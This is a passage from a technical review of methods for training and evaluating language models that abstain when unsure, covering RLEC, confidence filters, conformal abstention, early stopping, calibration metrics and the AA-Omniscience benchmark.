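Before they turned to stated confidence, Wu and colleagues tried training a model to answer only when its confidence met a threshold t given in the prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on competition mathematics, drew a new t between 0 and 1 for each problem, and tested the model on AIME 2024 during the first 60 training steps. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. At t = 0 it abstained too much and was often less accurate than a model trained with ordinary RL. At t = 1, where it should answer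 only if certain, it still gave wrong answers. They concluded that random thresholds make the optimisation too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He and colleagues blame two more specific faults. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size in any group with only two reward values, so thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 often produced the same update. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help. The penalty also grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1, rising from 9 at t = 0.9 to 99 at t = 0.99. If t is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average penalty is infinite. Removing only the division would therefore let a few very high thresholds dominate training.

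Their method, RLEC, removes the division and multiplies all three rewards by (1−t)^b. The table shows the rewards for right and wrong answers at each end of b's range.

| Threshold t | Right / wrong, b = 0 | Right / wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

The expected reward for answering becomes (1−t)^(b−1) × (p − t). Its sign depends only on whether p exceeds t, so b changes the strength of the training signal but not the best policy. On question B at t = 0.9, answering earns an expected −3 points when b is 0 and −0.3 when b is 1. RLEC starts at b = 0 so that the model learns early to respond to the threshold, then raises b steadily to 1 to keep later training stable.

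He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half from competition mathematics and half from HotpotQA with some evidence missing. The thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.9. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Correct answers therefore fell from roughly 55% to 41% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10%. Models trained with ordinary RLVR, with TruthRL's reward or with Wu and colleagues' original method barely responded to the threshold.

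An accuracy of 81% is still short of the 90% that the prompt requested. When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, a 30-billion-parameter version came within about 1.5 points of every requested accuracy, but it fell far short on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the size of the shortfall implies that only about 9% of the answers the larger model chose to give were right. It got 8% right when it had to answer every question, so its abstentions there were hardly better than random.

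Control was finer on AIME, where He and colleagues tested thresholds 0.01 apart. Abstention rose steadily as the threshold increased, and accuracy generally met the target. This held up to a threshold of 0.95, beyond the range used in training. At low thresholds, the model withheld many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

The evidence for removing the division is stronger than the evidence for the schedule. The abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped when the division was restored. They also overlapped when b stayed at 1. When b stayed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. When b stayed at 0.5, it learned late. Both of these models still ended with slightly better calibration than the scheduled version. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it gave the highest accuracy when the model had to answer,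 but the lead was less than half a point and each setting had one training run.

Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a model with limited capacity cannot serve every level of risk and must commit to the trade-off in its training penalty. They inferred this from models that were each trained with a single penalty, and did not try to train one model on several. RLEC is a counterexample to the strong form of their claim. The task shouldn't need much extra capacity, since a model that can estimate p only has to compare it with t. The adaptable model may still do somewhat worse than the right specialist, because He and colleagues did not compare RLEC with a set of models trained in the same way for one threshold each.

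### Stating a confidence and applying a rule

The table shows the results on questions A, B and C when a program answers only if the stated confidence is at least t. It uses the three sets of confidences from the start of the report. Points are averages per question, with an error penalty of 1 at t = 0.5 and 3 at t = 0.75.

| Confidence on A, B and C | Answers at t = 0.5 | Points | Answers at t = 0.75 | Points |
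|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 (equal to p) | A and B | 0.33 | A | 0.20 |
| 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 | All three | 0.13 | None | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 | All three | 0.13 | All three | −0.73 |

The rule is only as reliable as the confidence it receives. Rescaling can correct the overconfidence in the last row, but the developer has no number to rescale if the model only replies "I'm not sure".

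A stored confidence also makes the decisions consistent. If a user raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the rule can only remove answers. If the threshold is in the prompt instead, the model writes a new response each time, so it may abstain at 0.5 and answer at 0.75.

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the Brier score, and applied the rule to RLCR's stated confidences. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the requested level, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. At threshold t, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. All figures pool the eight benchmarks.

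| Size and method | Accuracy with no abstention | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, RLVR | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B, RLVR | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

The smaller RLCR model's shortfall looks like an artefact, because He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. A model that answers nothing at t = 0.9 but meets every other target has an average shortfall of exactly 0.09. RLCR's shortfall was 0.090 even on grade-school mathematics, where it was 93% accurate. It probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the shortfall would reflect caution rather than overconfidence.

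RLCR scored higher at the smaller model size, and RLEC scored higher at the larger. At equal coverage, the two larger models made errors at similar rates. With one training run each, neither method has a clear lead. RLEC could be more cautious than RLCR when the prompt called for it. It also offered finer control, because RLCR's stated confidences all had one decimal place, which meant that thresholds of 0.71 and 0.79 produced the same decisions.

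### Filtering the answers of a fixed model

Terven and colleagues tested whether a developer with a small computing budget should train the model to abstain or train a separate filter. They used Qwen3-14B, without extended reasoning, on short factual questions from TriviaQA. They trained with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and ran the main tests at 0.65 and 0.85.

For the RL approach, they put the threshold in the prompt and used the score from the previous table as the reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. They trained four variants on 504 questions, with three random seeds each:

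- The baseline compared responses in groups of four and showed each question with one threshold.
- A variant with larger groups compared eight responses at a time.
- Another kept the larger groups and showed each question with all three thresholds.
- A control used the same prompts as that variant, but its reward always assumed a threshold of 0.75.

In the filter approach, the original model always gave its best answer. The simpler filter took the true-or-false version of token probability from the same model and rescaled it using 500 graded questions. The learned selector began the same way, except that Terven and colleagues first trained a small set of added weights to predict correctness, using 8,000 graded answers, four for each of 2,000 questions.

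The table averages the scores and coverage over both test thresholds. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions, which the training did not include.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| RL, groups of four | −0.009 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.038 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
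| RL, groups of eight | −0.001 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.036 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| RL, all thresholds | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| RL, fixed reward | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| Simple filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

Every RL variant did far better than the untrained model with the same kind of prompt, but none of the differences between variants was reliable. The largest came from making the reward depend on the threshold, which improved the score by 0.051 and 0.075 with two seeds but lowered it by 0.019 with the third. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut coverage by only about 2 points. Coverage fell just as much in the control with a fixed reward, so the wording of the prompt could account for the whole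 drop.

These results fit the RLEC experiments, because Terven and colleagues' reward is the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1. They point out that the threshold t can influence training only through groups that contain an abstention. If every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the mean cancels the shift. The runs were also short, at 252 updates, so they are weak evidence against RL in general.

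The learned selector gave more answers than the simple filter and made fewer errors, and it did so for all three seeds. Coverage rose from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9% with the selector, and almost all of that gain came at the higher threshold, t = 0.85. There the filter released two answers out of 2,000, while the selector released 21% with an error rate of 11%. At t = 0.65 both released about 40%, with an error rate of 23% for the filter and 16% for the selector.

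The improvement came from better discrimination, with AUROC rising from 0.779 to 0.852 on TriviaQA. Terven and colleagues saw no improvement when they used the same 8,000 graded answers only to rescale the simple filter's score.

On NQ-Open, the selector still scored below a system that never answers. At t = 0.65, it needed an error rate below 35% to earn points, but its error rate was 46%. At t = 0.85, the limit was 15% and the error rate was 34%. Its AUROC of 0.787 was respectable, so the calibration may explain much of the problem. Terven and colleagues had set it on TriviaQA and left it unchanged. Damani and colleagues' classifiers also lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

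Some of the failure comes from the grader. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses from both datasets, with ChatGPT proposing labels and one person checking them. They found that the exact-match grader had wrongly rejected 40 answers and wrongly accepted none. Correcting only the reviewed answers raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.006). A full review might raise the score above zero, so the result neither shows nor rules out a benefit from answering.

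The three selector runs took 1.9 hours of training and the twelve RL runs took 23.7 hours, all on a single machine. These figures compare training times in practice, not under equal conditions, because the selector used more questions.

### The PPO critic as a free scorer

A developer who trains with PPO already has a critic that can serve as the scorer. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues' critic was less well calibrated than stated confidence trained with the RLCR reward (calibration error of 0.070 against 0.032) and separated correct from incorrect answers less well (AUROC of 0.909 against 0.955). On AIME 2025, the critic was better calibrated (0.042 against 0.077) and separated the answers almost as well.

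On SimpleQA's factual questions, the critic was less well calibrated than stated confidence, but its AUROC was slightly higher (0.73 compared with 0.70). The comparison is loose because the two methods scored different models' answers, but it suggests that a developer could fix part of the critic's problem by rescaling its output using graded factual questions.

### Filters with a statistical guarantee

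Unlike these methods, conformal abstention guarantees a particular error rate under certain conditions. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) score an answer by how well it agrees with other answers sampled from the model. In their experiments, the model gives one main answer and ten more samples, then judges how many of the samples match the main answer. The filter abstains if the number of matches is below a cut-off.

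To set the cut-off, a developer runs the system on n graded questions and chooses the lowest cut-off for which

(number of wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 999 graded questions and α = 5%, the filter may release at most 49 wrong answers. The chance that a new question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5%, provided that it comes from the same source as the graded ones. (The exact condition, exchangeability, is that the order of the questions carries no information.) The guarantee is an average over possible sets of graded questions, so an unlucky set can produce a higher error rate.

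The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the filter answers only question A, 3.3% of all questions get a wrong answer, which meets the limit, but the selective risk is 10%. A filter that answers one question in ten could meet the same limit with half its answers wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that a user can see whether the system has answered, so the error rate among answers is the more useful number. Their alternative bounds that rate but treats accuracy on the graded questions as the true accuracy, which is risky when few questions have been graded.

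*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) directly controls selective risk, the error rate among released answers. The method calculates an upper confidence limit on this rate for each possible cut-off, then uses the cut-off that releases the most answers while keeping the limit below α. If no cut-off qualifies, the procedure reports that the requested rate is unattainable, which is more useful than a filter that misses its target without warning.

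This stronger guarantee requires more data. Suppose a developer tries 20 cut-offs and wants 95% certainty that the error rate is below 10%. If 500 graded answers pass a cut-off, the simpler of the paper's two formulas requires an observed error rate of about 2% or less, while the other, an exact binomial bound, allows up to about 6%. The proof requires the developer to fix the list of cut-offs in advance and correct for its length. The paper's step-by-step algorithm omits both steps, so a developer should follow the theorem.

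No guarantee makes the underlying score more informative. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a lower bound on abstention proved by Kotte. If a model's error rate is μ and the error limit is α, a method that makes no assumptions about the data must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. For the mix of A, B and C, with μ = 43% and α = 10%, that is 37%. Only a filter that withholds only wrong answers could reach this minimum. A filter that can use only the identity of the question must abstain on both B and C, which make up 67% of the questions.

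The guarantee also lapses when the questions change. A cut-off set on TriviaQA promises nothing about NQ-Open.

### Stopping partway through the reasoning

A filter that waits for the finished answer can protect the user from an error, but it doesn't save the compute used to generate that answer. *Knowing When to Quit* instead estimates the chance of success after every token and stops generation when that chance falls below r, the value of abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one 0, r is also the minimum probability of being correct at which the model should answer.

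A small network with roughly 10,000 parameters makes the estimate from the model's internal state. It learns from complete solutions, in which every point is labelled by whether the final answer was right. A PPO critic learns to make much the same estimate, and its weakness at locating errors would not matter here, because the decision to stop depends only on the chance of eventual success.

The experiments tested two models on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The table shows each method's accuracy on the 10% of OlympiadBench problems it answered when it abstained on the other 90%.

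| Decision point | Phi-3-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 16% | 43% |
| Before the solution starts | 34% | 69% |
| After 100 tokens | 33% | 75% |
| At any token | 64% | 91% |

Watching the whole solution worked much better than deciding early. It kept 63% to 86% of the computing savings of a decision made in advance at an abstention rate of 10%, and 92% to 95% at a rate of 90%. A network trained on one of the two mathematics sets also worked well on the other. The comparison leaves out a filter that scores the finished solution, which would save no computation but would have more information. The experiments therefore support stopping midway as a way to save computation, but they don't establish that it is the most accurate way to abstain.

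The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose r is 0.5 and the estimate has fallen to 0.4, but the next step will either raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. An estimate of 0.4 implies a 37.5% chance of the rise. Taking that step before deciding is worth 0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.65, more than the 0.5 from stopping now. The paper's proofs are consistent with this. They show that, with exact estimates, the rule is at least as good as either never abstaining or deciding at the start whether to abstain, but a later check can beat it if solutions recover. Models that often correct themselves may need a lower cut-off or a minimum length before stopping.

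### Choosing where to put the decision

A threshold in the prompt suits products in which the harm an error would do varies between requests and the reply goes straight to the user. It needs no extra software when the model is in use. RLEC shows that training can make a model respond to the threshold, but the developer still has to measure accuracy at each threshold and on each kind of question, since answers given at a 90% threshold may not be correct 90% of the time.

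Stated confidence is the better default for a developer who is already training the model with RL and can check its answers. Users with different thresholds can use the same response, and a few hundred graded answers are enough to start correcting the model's stated confidence for a new subject. The conformal procedures work with any score, so they can also set the cut-off for stated confidence.

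A separate filter is the practical choice when the developer cannot retrain the model or has little computing time, and Terven and colleagues' results favour it at that scale. The filter can be replaced without changing the model's answers, but it can't improve them. If long reasoning takes up most of the computing time, the same kind of scorer can run during the response and stop attempts that are unlikely to succeed.

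## Judging whether a model knows its limits

A drop in wrong answers after training doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything about its limits. A model could halve its wrong answers by abstaining on a random half of the questions. Testing whether a model knows its limits requires several measurements, most of which can mislead on their own.

### Three baselines

The tester should choose the error penalty λ first, since it determines how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one. At that penalty, the trained model should outscore three simpler systems: one that always abstains, one that always answers, and the original model with a confidence filter.

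A model that always abstains scores 0, and trained models can score lower. In an early phase of their work, Terven and colleagues compared training that penalised errors with training on a right-or-wrong reward, using three models and two sets of factual questions. Penalising errors raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, but five of the six resulting scores were still below zero.

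Always answering is the harder baseline to beat when a model knows a lot. At λ = 1, a model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time earns 0.8 points per question. If training leads it to answer 70% of questions correctly, 5% incorrectly and abstain on the rest, it makes half as many errors but earns only 0.65.

A poorly tuned filter makes the trained model look better than it should in the comparison. Terven and colleagues tested a simple filter on TriviaQA. It scored −0.075 with raw probabilities and 0.024 after they rescaled the probabilities using 500 graded questions. All four of their RL variants scored between these values, so they beat the raw filter but not the rescaled one.

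Chance can also produce an apparent improvement, so the test needs several training runs and questions that were not used to choose the method. Terven and colleagues chose their main comparisons before testing and calculated uncertainty across both questions and runs. Their largest RL effect, 0.036 points, had a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084, which includes zero.

### Coverage and selective risk together

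Coverage and selective risk together determine the score. If a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0, then

score per question = coverage × (1 − selective risk − t)

Readers can use this formula to check a published result. At t = 0.75, a system with 40% coverage and 20% selective risk earns 0.02 points per question. A system with 60% coverage and 30% selective risk loses 0.03 points per question, even though it answers more questions correctly.

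The formula works only for one threshold at a time. Terven and colleagues' simple filter averaged 20.2% coverage and 23.0% selective risk over two thresholds. Applying the formula to these averages and the average threshold gives 0.004, about a sixth of the true average score.

Percentages also need the number of answers beside them. At t = 0.85, the same filter released two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, both right, and one of 500 NQ-Open answers, which was wrong. Its selective risk was therefore 0% on TriviaQA and 100% on NQ-Open, but both figures are based on too few answers to mean much.

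### Why ECE fell

ECE can fall even if the model has learned nothing about which of its answers are right. The table shows four possible results on a test of 100 questions. In the last column, a program gives the model's answer only if the stated confidence is at least 75%, the threshold for answering at λ = 3.

| Model | Right | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
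| Original | 50 | 90% on every answer | 0.40 | 0.50 | −100 |
| More accurate | 70 | 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | −20 |
| Less confident | 50 | 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| More discriminating | 50 | 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 40% on the rest (10 right) | 0.15 | 0.80 | +10 |

The more accurate model has half the original's ECE, but only because it got 20 more questions right. The less confident model has a perfect ECE but no way to choose which questions to answer. Only the more discriminating model scores above zero.

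Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves, so they also report the overconfidence error. In this example, that error also falls, from 0.40 to 0.20, so it doesn't solve the problem. A more direct check is to compare the two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. If the more accurate model kept all 50 of the original's right answers and added 20, there are 80 such questions. Both models are right on 62.5% of them and state 90% confidence, so both have an ECE of 0.275 on those questions.

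### Answers the model withheld

To measure how abstaining affects a model's score, a tester can ask the declined questions again and require an answer. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 15 of those 40 right when it has to answer. At λ = 1, answering all 40 would have lost 10 points, so abstaining on all of them was better.

But that average can hide mistakes. The 40 questions might consist of 10 like question A, where p is 0.9, and 30 like question C, where p is 0.2. Answering just the ten would have earned about 8 points. We can tell the two kinds apart by sampling several forced answers to each question. Che and colleagues ran a test of this sort and found that their collapsed model could still answer the easy questions it had stopped attempting.

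Forcing a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline may understate what it knows, because training may have made it worse at answering them. Testers can compare its accuracy with the original model's on the same questions. If the original gets 60% right and the trained model only 35%, either training damaged the model's knowledge or the prompt used to force an answer fails to draw it out. On multiple-choice questions, testers must also allow for lucky guesses.

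### New subjects and questions without answers

Methods that work on familiar questions often fail on unfamiliar ones. Terven and colleagues' selector scored below zero on its second dataset, and the average ECE of the model trained with RLCR rose from 0.03 on its training subject to 0.21 on other subjects. A test should therefore include a subject that the developer did not use to train the model or rescale its confidence.

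If the score drops on the new subject, rescaling the confidence with a few hundred graded questions from that subject helps find the cause. If this restores most of the score, the main problem was calibration. If it doesn't, the confidence probably can't separate right answers from wrong ones there, and a new threshold won't help much.

Unanswerable questions, such as those in AbstentionBench, test a different ability, so their results should be reported separately. They are most informative when each is paired with an answerable version, such as the question about the dog's prednisone dose with and without the dog's weight. A model that abstains on 85% of the unanswerable versions and 60% of the answerable ones has mostly learned to avoid the topic. A model that abstains on 70% and 5%, respectively, is much better at noticing missing information.

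### Does stated confidence reflect knowledge?

A model that abstains whenever it states low confidence may still not know its limits, because the confidence and the decision may both come from the same poor judgement about the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering.

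Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told it could later abstain. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Every question therefore had an answer to grade, even when the model abstained. In every test, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but only by 3 to 26 percentage points.

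Kumaran used AUROC to assess how well each measure of confidence predicted whether an answer was right and, separately, whether the model would show that answer. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC for stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the decision to show the answer than for predicting correctness. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

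This gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is faulty. Suppose a model states exactly p on questions A, B and C, and abstains only on C. Its confidence predicts whether it abstains with an AUROC of 1, but whether it is correct with an AUROC of only 0.82. The gap is 0.18, even though no confidence based only on the question could be more accurate.

To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the four models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (0.49). If the remainder were extra knowledge about the answer, it should have predicted both. Token probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in these models, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

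The case is weaker for the reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests, but token probability is a poor measure of what these models know because their uncertainty is spread across the reasoning. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was right, but a single outcome provides little information about p, so even a perfectly accurate confidence would help to predict the decision after that adjustment.

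Most of the evidence from models' internal states comes from Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran trained linear predictors on the model's internal state just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The predictors identified whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the internal state towards low stated confidence, in a direction independent of token probability, made the model abstain more often. The state behind the confidence rating therefore appears to influence whether the model abstains, although it is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

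Kumaran does not identify what kind of training causes the gap, but suggests that current tuning may reward caution and abstention without tying them closely to correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results show that rewards that score stated confidence against an answer key tie that confidence to correctness. The two-stage test could show whether such training also ties the decision to abstain more closely to correctness.

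Agreement between a trained model's stated confidence and its decisions to abstain is weak evidence that it knows its limits. A better test is whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, including among the answers it withheld. The range of confidences also matters. On one of the datasets, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so its stated confidence provided almost no information.

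### Grading errors

Every test described so far, except the one on unanswerable questions, needs a grader that recognises right answers. Exact matching often misses them. In Terven and colleagues' review of 150 responses, exact matching had marked 62 wrong, but 40 of those were valid. The responses were chosen to cover different kinds of decisions, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole test. An earlier review of another 150 responses found only 11 valid answers marked wrong.

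A grader that rejects valid answers makes a model look overconfident. If a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and 80 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If the grader rejects ten of the right answers, measured accuracy falls to 70% and ECE rises to 0.10. When the model is forced to answer questions it had abstained on, the same grading error makes those answers look worse, so abstaining seems wiser than it was.

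A grader that judges meaning can accept different wording, but it makes its own mistakes. Terven and colleagues tried one that agreed with the expected label on 44 of 56 difficult test cases, or 79%. They had required 90% agreement, so they did not adopt it.

Hedged guesses are hard to grade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade answers to difficult factual questions. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model replies that it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the right answer, but the grader must mark the reply as not attempted.

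Other rules would give very different scores. Suppose a model makes 40 hedged guesses and 10 of them include the right answer. At λ = 1:

- Treating every hedged guess as an abstention gives 0 points.
- Grading each guess as right or wrong gives 10 − 30 = −20 points.
- Crediting the right guesses and treating the others as abstentions gives +10 points.

Giving credit for correct hedged guesses without penalising wrong ones rewards a model for hedging every answer. Treating every hedged guess as an abstention removes that reward, but the model can then suggest false answers without penalty, and a user may still act on them. The tester should choose a rule before grading and read a sample of hedged replies to check that the grader follows it.

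### How AA-Omniscience scores models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes AA-Omniscience results for most leading systems. The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated agent using GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Scores therefore depend partly on how cautious this instruction makes each model.

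The benchmark has two main measures of reliability:

- index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The index uses an error penalty of 1. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partly correct one or an abstention. It is easily confused with selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among all the answers the model gave.

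The table compares the two for four models in the 2025 results. Missing figures were calculated from the published ones. Selective risk here excludes partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% | −6 |
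| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, but when the models did answer, they were about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku abstained much more often, but it also had much less knowledge.

A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean poor judgement either. If a model had a p of 0.9 on every question, the best policy at λ = 1 would be to answer them all. It would get 10% wrong and never abstain, so this rate would be 100%.

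A model that always abstained would have an index of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from one half to one third. The model that abstained most in the 2025 results still attempted 42% of the questions.

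Results also vary by subject. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics, so the overall index may be a poor guide for a developer who works in one field.

### The latest figures

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions and a new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are not directly comparable with those from the original version. The company keeps most of the questions private to prevent developers from training on them. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, which suggests that training on the public ones had not distorted the results.

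Hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* differ widely. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest was 4%, for both Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable's two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it did not get right (its hallucination rate), but only about 13% of all its answers were wrong (its selective risk).

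A model that knows almost nothing can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy. The third-lowest rate on the new version, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On an older leaderboard for the original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest was 1%, for the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose that, out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one on which it had previously abstained. It would still give 12 wrong answers, but the number of questions it did not get right would fall from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

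This also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The extra right answers would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate, so the model's overall score would fall slightly. The net score doesn't have this fault, because every right answer raises it.

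### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort on the original version, down from 92% for its predecessor. The score can't show whether OpenAI trained the model to abstain. The same drop could come from a penalty on wrong answers, preference data that favour admitting doubt, or examples of unanswerable questions. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy rose only modestly.

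OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

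The 4.2% and the 51% don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests and may use different definitions, but outsiders have little way to reconcile them. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical document about the model, gave "barely any details" of the internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without the questions, the grading rule and the share of questions the model declined, a reader can't tell whether the 4.2% reflects knowledge, caution or an easy test.
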